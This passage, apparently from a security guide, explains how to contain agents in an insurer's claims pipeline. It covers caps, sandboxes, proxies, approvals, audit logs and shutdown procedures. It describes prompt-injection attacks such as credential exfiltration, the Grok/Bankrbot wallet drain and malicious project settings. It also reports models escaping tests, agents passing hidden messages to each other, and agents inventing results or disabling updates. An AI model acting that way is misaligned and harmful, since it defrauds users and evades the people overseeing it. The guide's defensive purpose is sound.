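As of mid-2026, nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026). AIMS, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers delegation explicitly. NHIMG's *AIMS and agent identity* explains that a system following the draft must track who delegated the authority, what that authority allows and when it ends.

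Delegation through long chains of agents is the least settled part. WorkOS, which sells login software, says that OAuth's usual method works when one agent acts for one user, but that problems start when agent A starts agent B and B calls agent C. It tells companies that depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer".

The insurer can enforce the narrowing rule without waiting for a standard because its chain is short and a single authorisation server under its control issues every token. If it replaced C or D with an agent run by another company, the two companies would first have to agree on what each field means, whose server may issue tokens, and how quickly one must act when the other withdraws an approval.

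## Limiting the damage from a compromised agent

Any of the checks described so far can fail, and an attacker needs only one claim that gets past all of them. The insurer therefore has to limit how much money and customer data it can lose through such a claim before it knows which agent the attacker will reach.

### Why the insurer should expect a failure

The argument for assuming breach has three premises:

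1. Every check that depends on a model's behaviour misses some attacks.
2. The pipeline makes a great many decisions. At 200 claims a day, it handles 73,000 claims a year.
3. Small miss rates add up. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is hostile, and all the checks together miss 1% of hostile claims. The insurer then receives 73 hostile claims a year, and the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁷³, or about 52%. Over three years it is 89%.

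If the premises hold, the insurer should expect an eventual failure and limit the possible loss in advance. The third premise is disputable because nobody knows the true miss rate. If the checks missed only 0.01% of hostile claims, the yearly chance of a failure would fall to 0.7%. But the risk also depends on the possible damage. Anthropic reports that this has grown as its agents gained access, even while better models and safeguards made failures rarer. A 0.7% yearly chance of losing £1 million means an average loss of about £7,300 a year, which would soon exceed the cost of a program that adds up the day's payments.

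Limiting the damage an agent can do works whether or not an attack caused the failure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three reasons besides an attack that an agent may do something dangerous: it takes more initiative than the user wanted, it misjudges how much an action will affect, or it pursues a goal of its own. The company had not seen the last of these in practice. In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

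### The blast radius of D and O

An agent's blast radius is the most damage that can follow if an attacker controls it. With its original permissions, D can make 200 payments of £5,000, so its blast radius is £1,000,000 a day. Now suppose the payment service refuses any payment that would take the day's total above £40,000. If N is the number of payments allowed each day, L the limit on each and K the daily cap, the most that D can pay out in T days is

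T × min(N × L, K).

| Time until someone stops D | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £1,000,000 | £40,000 |
| 5 days | £5,000,000 | £200,000 |
| 67 days | £67,000,000 | £2,680,000 |

The cap cuts the loss by 96% in every row, but the loss still grows until someone notices. The last row comes from *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), which cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations take 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, considers an agent that departs from its operator's intent indistinguishable from an insider attack, and wants organisations to respond within minutes.

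A £40,000 cap also delays honest claims. If all 200 claims were as large as the burst pipe claim, the insurer would owe £318,000 a day, and the cap would cover only 25 of them. The insurer could instead require a manager to review the payments made so far before releasing another £40,000, which would mean seven releases on a full day. The blast radius would then be £40,000 between reviews, provided the manager would notice something wrong.

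These figures apply if D can choose how much to pay. If the payment service also requires a token for one approved amount, a compromised D can't choose the amount, and the worst case depends on who can influence the approved amounts.

O has a larger blast radius than D, even though O has no payment permission, because it can misdirect B, C and D and distort or ignore whatever A reports.

| Harm | If an attacker controls D | If an attacker controls O |
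|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to £40,000 a day | Up to £40,000 a day, through D |
| Customer data | The account details D receives | Any record B can look up, sent out through C |
| Honest claims | Payments that never arrive | Claims refused, delayed or sent to the wrong agent |

The cap limits the money in both columns because the payment service enforces it regardless of who controls D. It doesn't limit the damage in the other two rows. If B can open 40,000 customer records, a limit of three lookups per claim reduces the exposure to 600 records a day. For refused claims, the insurer can track the number and have a person investigate when it jumps.

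### Removing a capability or slowing an attacker

One test for a security control is "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?", as quoted in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a commentary on the framework that accompanies Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends controls that hold against an attacker with unlimited patience, such as credentials tied to a physical device and the absence of a network path. Its examples of controls that only make an attack tedious include rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message.

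| Control | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|
| D's system prompt forbids payments above £5,000 | Slows: another wording may work |
| A filter inspects claimants' emails | Slows: another email may get through |
| D can make one payment a minute | Slows: 200 payments take 200 minutes |
| The payment service refuses amounts above £5,000 | Removes the larger payment |
| D's environment has no route to the internet | Removes direct uploads |
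| The payment service caps the day's total at £40,000 | Removes the £1 million day, but the same sum can leave in 25 days |

Capable models weaken controls that only slow an attacker. A person might give up after an afternoon of rewording an email, but a model can produce thousands of versions overnight. Each attempt still costs money, however. If an attempt costs 50p and a success brings in £500, the attack is profitable only when more than 0.1% of attempts succeed. If extra obstacles raise the cost to £5, more than 1% must succeed. Such controls can therefore deter small frauds and give the insurer time to notice larger ones, but they should not be the only protection for a large sum.

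Capable models also find unplanned ways to reach a goal. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helped engineers respond to technical incidents. It could read production logs, post on Slack and draft documents. In November 2025, the team replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause before any engineer arrived. It then messaged a second agent, which could write code, and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached the live system.

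The edge through Slack had always been in the graph of agents, but the new model was the first to use it. The human review still worked because it did not depend on what the older model could do. Clinton advises designing for what the model will be able to do in six months. For the insurer, that means calculating blast radius from everything the permissions allow, including permissions today's agents never use. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from a company that sells access controls, similarly favours limiting what an agent can do over making each access decision smarter.

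### Separate environments and credentials out of reach

If all five agents ran on one machine with shared files, an attacker who took over A could try to read D's settings or change O's prompt. Separate environments remove that route. Anthropic uses a different kind for each of its main products:

- Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files.
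- Claude Code runs on the user's machine in a sandbox that allows changes inside the project folder and blocks the network by default.
- Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can reach only the folders the user has opened to it.

The temporary container has the smallest blast radius, but it also limits what Claude can do. In Cowork, the whole agent at first ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

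A sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent without network limits can send stolen files out, while one without file limits can escape the sandbox and regain the network. The insurer could divide its pipeline like this:

| Agent | Environment | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | A new one for each document | The program that collects its form |
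| B | Its own, apart from the database | The record lookup service |
| C | A new one for each claim | The search service and the pages it returns |
| D | Its own | The payment service |
| O | Its own | The programs that carry its messages |

Isolation can fail too. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (July 2026) also reported that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents a week earlier. In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held, and the weak points were parts the company had built itself. An insurer has even more reason than Anthropic to use standard sandboxes, which attackers have been testing for years.

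Clinton's rule for credentials is that an agent's environment should never hold one worth stealing. The web version of Claude Code follows it when the agent sends changes to GitHub:

1. The agent's environment holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the change goes to the permitted branch of the project.
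3. It attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

A similar proxy between D and the payment service would keep the payment key out of D's environment. But if the proxy attached the key to every request, a compromised D could still misuse the key without stealing it. Step 2 is therefore as important to the insurer as keeping the key secret.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

An attacker who controls an agent still has to get data out of the system. Clinton calls a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, as long as the agent cannot change or bypass the proxy that enforces the list.

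In a February 2026 exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic's safeguards in and around the model compare an agent's actions with what the user wants. They didn't stop the attack because the user had entered the instructions. The company concluded that only controls in the agent's environment could have stopped it, by blocking the upload and keeping the credentials file out of reach. When the team investigating the attack shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that internal agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked the prompt up.

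A list of approved destinations can allow too much. In the Cowork attack described earlier, the attacker sent a user's files out through Anthropic's own service, which was an approved address. Anthropic now treats approving an address as allowing every function available there. It placed the corrected check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish the attacker's request from any other customer's. The insurer faces the same problem if an outside company runs its agents' models, because every agent must then connect to that company. The proxy should check that each request goes to the right address and uses the insurer's own account.

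C is harder to restrict because it has to read pages from across the web, and a request for a page can carry data in the page's address. The insurer can let C open only pages that the search service returned. It should still keep private data away from C, since an attacker could control a page that C is allowed to open.

### Actions that the insurer can undo

Clinton recommends letting an email agent write drafts for a person to send, and removing the delete function from an agent's tools if deletion is the failure the organisation fears most. Cowork lets users open a folder for reading and writing but not deleting. These limits keep the agent useful and make mistakes easier to repair.

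Bank transfers are hard to recall, so the payment service could hold each day's payments until 5 p.m. and let a handler cancel any of them before then. If the insurer discovered an attack at 3 p.m., it would lose no money from that day's payments, but the policyholder with the burst pipe would wait a few hours longer. A delay offers no such protection for customer records, because nobody can recall data once it has left the insurer's systems.

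### What human approval catches

One possible safeguard is to have a person approve each action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. An experiment gives better evidence of whether they are.

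Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated approver, the model behind Claude Code's automatic mode.

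| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The approver blocked 89% of the commands. Requiring both the approver and a tester to agree would have stopped only six more. However, the testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. A claims handler who is accountable for a payment may check more carefully, at least for the first few payments.

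Limiting what an agent can reach makes many permission requests unnecessary. Sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. If the claims pipeline required approval for each of 2,000 daily actions, the same reduction would leave 320 requests a day, still too many to review carefully.

An automated approver avoids human fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. The 17% miss rate given earlier for Anthropic's approver comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. Many risky changes were edits to project files, which the approver does not review.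 The two tests used different kinds of cases, so the insurer would need to measure any approver on its own claims.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they show that users read plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want human approval wherever an error would be costly or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is required.

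The insurer could sensibly require a manager's approval for payments above £3,000, payments to a recently changed account and the release of another £40,000. The approval screen for a £40,000 release should highlight the largest payments and any account that appears twice, since a manager is unlikely to study 25 routine claims. The insurer can also repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff by occasionally adding a payment they should refuse and setting the payment service to block it even if they approve it.

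### Logs that connect the agents

Suppose the insurer discovers that it overpaid a claim by £500. If each agent has its own log, D's will show a valid instruction and C's a valid price, and nobody may be able to tell where the error began. The six agencies describe this problem and recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. Each entry should carry the claim number and point to the entries that led to it:

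| Entry | Source | Event | Result of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Reports a £2,600 invoice | The claimant's email |
| 2 | O | Asks for the usual price | 1 |
| 3 | C | Opens three web pages | 2 |
| 4 | C | Returns £2,000 to £2,600 | 3 |
| 5 | Price program | Stores £2,350 as the amount to pay | 1, 4 |
| 6 | D | Requests payment of £2,350 | 5 |

Starting at entry 6 and following the last column backwards, an investigator reaches the three web pages.

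The programs around the agents should write the log, and the agents should have no way to change it. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. The log has to cover every route agents can use to exchange text, including shared files. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* reports that agents left one another messages for months without anyone noticing.

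Isolation can get in the way of monitoring. Many companies run security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers. When they tried Cowork, that software could not track what Claude did inside the virtual machine that contained it. In May, Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledged was not the same as live monitoring. By July, Clinton was describing a stream that sends each tool call, with its parameters and outcome, to the company's monitoring system. The stream includes the text of prompts by default, so an insurer would have to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

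### Detecting an attack in time

Some events, such as a payment request above D's limit, need little interpretation. Claude Code's automated approver stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and hands over to a person. The insurer could apply a similar rule to each claim. It could also place an invented customer in the database, adapting the string that Anthropic's team added to its Slack thread. No genuine claim will concern that customer, so someone should investigate if B looks up the record.

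A slow fraud produces no such signal. The claimant who gains £500 a time stays within every limit. Only a rise in average repair prices or a later check with plumbers would expose him. The caps matter most against this kind of attack because it may continue for weeks.

The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. However, a claimant who could make agent A look compromised might use such rules to stop every claim. The insurer should therefore first hold only the suspicious claim, and restrict the agent only when several unrelated claims show the same problem or when a single action could do serious harm.

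### Stopping one agent while the others work

At 2 p.m., a handler discovers the planted page of repair prices. The log shows that C opened it for 12 claims, of which D has already paid nine. The insurer has to stop C without losing the work of the other agents or leaving false prices in it:

1. The program around O stops sending tasks to C and puts them in a queue. Claims that already have a sound price continue.
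2. The authorisation server withdraws C's credentials. Engineers save a copy of its environment for the investigation and shut it down.
3. A program marks C's 12 prices as invalid, along with every amount calculated from them.
4. The payment service refuses the three unpaid claims because their stored amounts are no longer valid.
5. Engineers block the page, start C from its last approved version in a clean environment, and give it the three claims and the queue.
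6. A handler reviews the nine payments. If each was £500 too high, the insurer has lost £4,500.

If C kept notes from one claim to the next, step 3 would also have to cover every later claim that used them.

D needs more care because someone might stop it after it requests a payment but before it records the result. If its program restarted, obtained a new token and repeated the request, the insurer could pay twice. After restarting, the program should check which claims the payment service has paid before requesting any payment.

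Stopping O halts the whole pipeline because every message passes through it, so the insurer needs a way to hand open claims to people, with A's forms and B's answers attached. The six agencies recommend designing systems to keep partly working when a component fails, and to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. For example, if the payment service cannot reach the policy decision point, it should hold the payment, even though an honest customer may have to wait.

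Someone also needs the authority to order these measures. Anthropic advises deciding in advance who may take a service offline or withdraw a credential, and how fast. Clinton describes three levels of shutdown in Cowork: disconnecting every user from outside services, removing access from one group, or disabling only the functions that change data in one service. The insurer could similarly stop the whole pipeline, stop one agent, or let D prepare payments without sending them. The insurer can also return an agent to an earlier version, but this does not recover money or data already sent.

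### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

In May 2026, an attacker obtained about $174,000 in cryptocurrency by using one company's agent to instruct another's. Bankrbot is an agent that makes cryptocurrency transactions for users of X. Its operator, Bankr, automatically gives a wallet to every X account that interacts with it, including that of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The attacker sent Grok an encoded message, Grok produced a transfer instruction, and Bankrbot sent three billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to the attacker. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

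BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement in which Bankr attributed the loss to prompt injection and said that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. The attacker did not need to take over that account or steal a key, because Bankrbot treated Grok's text as permission to spend. A check on the sender's identity would have passed, since the instruction did come from Grok.

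The wallet's permissions had also expanded. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankrbot's full transfer functions. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* instead describes the attacker identifying such a token in the wallet beforehand. If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider could increase an agent's authority by sending it a token. For the insurer, this would be like a claimant being able to raise D's payment limit, so only the insurer's staff should be able to change that limit.

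Bankr's developers had disabled Grok's access before, in March 2025, after the chatbot used Bankrbot to issue 17 new tokens, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). By May 2026, the two agents could interact again. When an organisation withdraws an agent's access, it should record why and what must change before anyone restores it.

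A cap enforced outside both models would have limited the loss regardless of how the attacker worded the message. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the theft would have taken nearly six months. A delay before large transfers would have given someone a chance to cancel this one. Instead, recovery depended on finding the attacker. According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, the attacker returned 80% of the funds after being identified and contacted. That left about $35,000 missing.

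## What suppliers should build in and what deployers must add

The insurer can cap D's daily payments on its own, but it cannot retrain the model D runs on, change the protocol that connects agents to tools, or rewrite a search tool on another company's servers. CISA wants makers to take ownership of their customers' security. A pipeline has several makers, including the insurer because it assembles the parts, so someone has to work out which maker can provide each protection.

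### Which party can provide which protection

| Party | What it is best placed to provide | What it should ship by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training against prompt injection, attack results for each model version | A fixed version that changes only when the customer chooses |
| Framework or protocol maker | Separate places for instructions and data, a point where a check can stop a tool call | No tools until the customer grants them, one identity per agent, logging switched on |
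| Tool supplier | Narrow functions, signed releases, notice of changes | Read-only access |
| Deploying organisation | Knowledge of the task, the approvers and the loss it can bear | Limits, caps and an off switch, all in place before launch |

Only the developer can train the model to resist attacks, though the insurer can test it on its own insurance claims. Keeping the model version fixed matters because a new model can behave differently with the same permissions, as Anthropic found when its incident-response agent began asking another agent for code.

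Customers also depend on suppliers for records. In July, Clinton acknowledged that activity in Claude Cowork did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. Customers could collect a separate stream of events, but they could not add Cowork activity to the audit logs on their own. He advises buyers to ask suppliers to demonstrate seven controls: sign-in through the buyer's own staff directory, a list of permitted connectors, approval for individual actions, a sandbox, limits on outgoing traffic, an event stream and an off switch. Before a Cowork connector works, an administrator must enable it for the company, and each user must then authorise their own account.

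The insurer has to make some decisions itself, however good its suppliers are. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* tells organisations to consider where an agent runs and what it can access. No supplier can know that this insurer wants a manager to approve payments above £3,000.

One way to judge a supplier's defaults is to check what happens if the insurer's engineers configure nothing. A framework that offers separate identities but starts every agent under one shared account has the wrong default, because the agents will share that account unless an engineer changes the setting.

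### Security defaults in two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, reaches far more systems than any single product. In July, the project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads include repeat installations, so the number of systems is much smaller, but a weak security default would still spread widely.

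The version released on 28 July 2026 made the protocol's core stateless. Client and server no longer keep a shared record of their connection, so each request must contain what the server needs to interpret it. This suits Zero Trust because the server can check every request separately, although the server's developer still has to write that check.

McCaffrey (2026) reports in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* that the release also hardened authentication and introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. One new rule requires a client to check which authorisation server issued a response. Suppose B's program logs in to the customer database through one server and to an outside property register through another. If the register's server were hostile, it might trick the program into sending it a login code meant for the database. The program can detect this by checking the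 issuer. Under the retirement policy, the project must normally wait at least twelve months before removing a feature it has declared obsolete, which gives engineers time to adapt but lets old behaviour linger.

*The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec*, which Gustavo wrote before the final release, identifies three other changes that affect security: how requests reach the right server, which users can share stored results, and what a client fetches when it reads a tool's schema (the description of the values a tool accepts). A mistake with stored results could give one claims handler the customer record that B had looked up for another. Gustavo adds that correctly following the previous version does not in itself make a server vulnerable.

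Stronger login rules do not protect a server that has no login. The November 2025 version of the protocol left authorisation optional, so a buyer has to ask whether a particular server uses it. The protocol also cannot verify that a tool's description is honest, or that £6,200 is too much for a ceiling.

Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, two months later. Suppose the insurer replaced C with an agent run by a network of plumbers:

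1. O's program downloads the plumbers' "agent card", a file that lists the agent's skills, its address and the kinds of login it accepts.
2. The program obtains a credential by a route outside A2A.
3. It sends the question over an encrypted connection, with the credential attached.
4. The plumbers' server checks the credential and decides whether to answer.

Version 0.3, from July 2025, let publishers sign their cards but did not require it. A valid signature shows who published the card, but not whether the agent prices kitchens well. The card is also text from outside the company, so O's model should not treat it as an instruction.

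A2A lets companies cooperate without revealing their agents' prompts, memory or tools. That protects the plumbers' business secrets, but it also means the insurer can't inspect what shaped an answer. The insurer should give the plumbers' agent the same two-number form as C and trust its answers no more than it would trust a web page.

### The six-agency guidance

The agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It is advice, with no legal force. They sort the risks into five categories:

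| Risk | What it covers | Example in the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive permissions, stolen or false identities | D runs under a manager's login |
| Design and configuration | Unsafe set-up, outdated approvals, weak separation | C keeps the database access it had during a trial |
| Behaviour | Harmful shortcuts, deception, manipulation by attackers | O rejects difficult claims to meet a same-day target |
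| Structural | Failures that spread through connections | O and C repeat one question until the budget runs out |
| Accountability | Decisions that nobody can trace or explain | Five separate logs fail to explain a £500 overpayment |

The behaviour category includes failures that involve no attacker. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates because they require a restart. The structural category is the most specific to pipelines. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes planning, retrieval and execution agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept. One chooses a malicious tool, and its instructions spread because the agents trust one another, so an investigator could not trace the failure to a single faulty component.

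The recommendations follow the life of a system:

| Stage | Main readers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | An identity for each agent, points where a person can interrupt |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests by simulated attackers, approved tools, logging by default |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Threat modelling, gradual release, settings that fail safely |
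| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitoring, privilege reviews, human approval |

Operators can also use the design advice as a checklist when buying. But vendors and operators share the last two stages, so each could assume that the other has chosen the safe settings. Under Secure by Design, the vendor would choose them. The insurer's contract should name who is responsible for each setting, and the insurer should check the settings itself before launch.

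The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from several agents plus a person for high stakes. This recommendation needs care because agents that are copies of one model may all approve the same bad payment.

The agencies admit that the tools for judging agents are weak. Existing tests can give different results after a small change in wording, and they only partly reflect real conditions. These weaknesses are one reason for the agencies' most restrictive advice.

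### The dispute over low-risk use

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They argue that agents can behave unexpectedly, that every tool and data source gives attackers another way in, and that standards are immature. Until this changes, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. CISA's announcement repeats the warning about broad access but omits the low-risk rule.

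Some companies have already gone further. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. It argues that as agents take on the work of whole teams, refusing them means giving up more. It still sets limits, and judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for a general release in April.

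Clinton adds that a ban may not keep agents out. Employees connect them anyway, and the security team has no records of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. By July, an internal agent system was writing more than half of the code submitted at Anthropic. The system worked in temporary virtual machines without access to production keys, and a person reviewed the code before it was accepted.

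Anthropic sells agents, so it profits when other companies reach the same conclusion. It also has security engineers whom a medium-sized insurer could not hire. The agencies have the opposite bias, because they answer for attacks on critical infrastructure but not for the work lost when agents aren't used.

The disagreement turns on whether controls can make a dangerous task acceptable. The agencies' text is not entirely consistent about this. It restricts agents to low-risk tasks, yet describes approvals for high-stakes actions, which agents under that restriction should never take. Clinton assesses the task and its controls together, with four questions:

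1. What untrusted content does the agent take in?
2. What can it do, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it cause?
4. What can the operator observe?

His incident-response agent took in no untrusted content, and the worst outcome his team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. The agencies might well accept that agent too, but they would be much less likely to accept one that could take down a service.

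To answer the first question for D, the insurer has to trace the graph of agents back past O to its outermost sources.

The dispute matters little for D, because a conventional program can make the payments. O is the harder case because it handles personal data and some claims need judgement about what to do next. Both sides favour starting small. The insurer could let O propose the next step on claims below £500, have a handler confirm each proposal, and extend O's role only if handlers rarely have to correct it. Read strictly, the agencies' advice would still keep O away from customer data.

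### Anthropic's "Zero Trust for AI agents"

Anthropic published its white paper on 27 May, less than four weeks after the agencies' guidance. It sets out controls at three levels of maturity, so that an organisation can start with the minimum controls and strengthen them later.

The paper calls these levels Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. Anthropic's web page about the paper calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, and some later accounts copied those names. A supplier who advertises "Advanced" controls could therefore mean the paper's top level or the web page's middle one. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), from a company that sells access controls, quotes the paper's own names and summarises the controls:

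| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens | Certificates, mutual TLS | Keys in special hardware, proof of which software is running |
| Access | Fixed roles, refusal by default | Rules that consider context | A new decision at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data during processing |
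| Inputs and outputs | Format checks, pattern filters | Filters for known attacks and for meaning | Classifiers, human approval |
| Configuration | Version history | Signed settings | Systems that engineers replace instead of editing |

Foundation is enough only for small teams, and most organisations should aim for Enterprise. Static API keys no longer qualify even for Foundation. According to the paper, today's Advanced controls are likely to become the Enterprise standard in time, and today's Enterprise controls the minimum.

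The claims pipeline would not fit any one level, because its signed prompts and separate environments are Enterprise controls, while the new decision before each payment is Advanced. A higher level also does not always mean better protection. In the row on inputs and outputs, format checks are at the bottom and classifiers at the top, presumably because many agents have to accept free text that no format can describe. Where C can answer with two numbers, though, the format check removes the route for instructions, so a classifier would add little.

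Anthropic's workflow for putting the controls in place has eight phases:

1. Agree on the security, legal and business requirements.
2. Manage supply-chain risks, including with an inventory of AI components.
3. Define what each agent may do and when it must ask a person.
4. Defend against prompt injection.
5. Restrict access to tools.
6. Protect credentials.
7. Protect memory.
8. Measure the results.

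In the last phase, the priority is to measure dwell time, which is how long an anomaly lasts before a person notices it, and coverage, which is the share of alerts that somebody investigates. If the claims pipeline raises 40 alerts in a week and staff look into ten, coverage is 25%. The insurer then needs fewer false alarms or more investigators before it needs another detector.

The paper's advice on incidents is to "automate the bookkeeping", such as notes and evidence, and leave containment decisions to people. Yet its Enterprise level includes automatic containment, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber describes as ending sessions and withdrawing credentials. These recommendations are compatible if people choose the rules in advance and software applies them. Discussing the paper on their podcast *Practical AI*, Benson and Whitenack doubted that a company could wait for its security chief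 to wake up and approve a shutdown. The insurer could let software hold a single suspicious claim at night but call a manager before stopping O.

### Objections to the white paper

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the security advice competent but objects that the paper it criticizes names no authors and cites no sources. It also identifies factual errors. The criticized paper traces Zero Trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis by Stephen Marsh and then skips to NIST's 2020 guideline, omitting the Jericho Forum and John Kindervag. That paper also states that all US federal agencies must adopt Zero Trust by 2027, but civilian agencies had initial goals for 2024, and the Defense Department had 91 specific activities to complete by 2027.

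The critic argues that when a paper has no references, readers can judge the parts they cannot check only by the errors they catch elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on the paper for legal deadlines. It is a weaker objection to the controls, because a buyer can compare most of them with work by NIST or OWASP. Sean Connelly, who co-wrote the NIST guideline, recommended the paper for its support of least agency. The lack of sources matters most for empirical claims, such as the claim that AI has cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from months to hours.

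*Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* (2026) makes a different objection, that an agent can be authenticated, sandboxed and limited to approved tools and still do harm. Those controls establish who is acting and which tools are available, but not whether a particular action belongs to the task. For example, permission to read claim records should not also allow a claims agent to pay claims.

The article proposes a separate authority that issues a short-lived grant for each operation, and a program outside the agent that checks the grant before acting. If an agent delegates part of its task, the next agent gets a narrower grant. D's token for one payment of £1,590 works much the same way.

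The objection is strong against a company that stops at the Foundation level, where a fixed role may permit every payment. It is weaker against the Advanced level, where every action requires a new decision and access ends with the task. But the proposed grants, like D's token, would still authorise a payment even if a planted web page had inflated the amount.

### Third-party tools that change after approval

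The insurer has to check an outside tool's code, even though doing so does not vet the text the tool returns. The usual methods include reading the source, verifying signatures and pinning a version (refusing any other version until someone approves it).

The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions that staff regularly recheck. The list also protects against "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under a name much like a genuine one. An agent that searches for tools by name while it works could pick the attacker's tool unless it may use only listed tools.

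They also recommend a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components. Anthropic's workflow extends the idea to AI and adds each model's origin. The insurer's entry for C's search tool could list the supplier, the version, a digital fingerprint of the files, the tool's permissions and the date of the last check. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, the insurer can quickly find every agent that uses it. But the insurer cannot tell from the inventory whether a listed component is malicious.

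An attack can also come from something people rarely think of as a component, such as a project's settings. In Claude Code, project settings ran a command before the user had agreed to anything. A list of approved packages would not have helped, because the developer had installed nothing from the project. Users could avoid strangers' projects, but only Anthropic could change what its program did at start-up. Anthropic now advises other makers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

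Pinning works for a tool on the insurer's own machines, but not for a remote one that its supplier can change. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory and recommends trying any others on fake data first. If C's search tool runs on a supplier's servers, the insurer could do the following:

1. Test the tool on invented repairs, in an environment with no customer data.
2. Require notice of changes in the contract.
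3. Keep checking C's answers against the two-number form.
4. Repeat 50 invented questions every night, and alert an engineer if the average price moves by more than 10%.
5. Give staff a switch that disconnects the tool and sends its work to a person.

The nightly test would catch a careless change, but a dishonest supplier might recognise the test questions and answer them correctly. The form and the price limits would still restrict what a false answer could do.

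Pinning also conflicts with other advice in the white paper. According to Pomerium, Anthropic recommends automatic updates wherever a failed update would be tolerable, because attackers now exploit known flaws so quickly that waiting for approval is riskier. Unsigned updates should never be installed. The insurer could update operating systems and ordinary libraries automatically, but test changes to an agent's tools for a day before installing them. A signature would not protect the insurer if an attacker controlled a supplier's release system, so the limits on each agent must still apply after an update.

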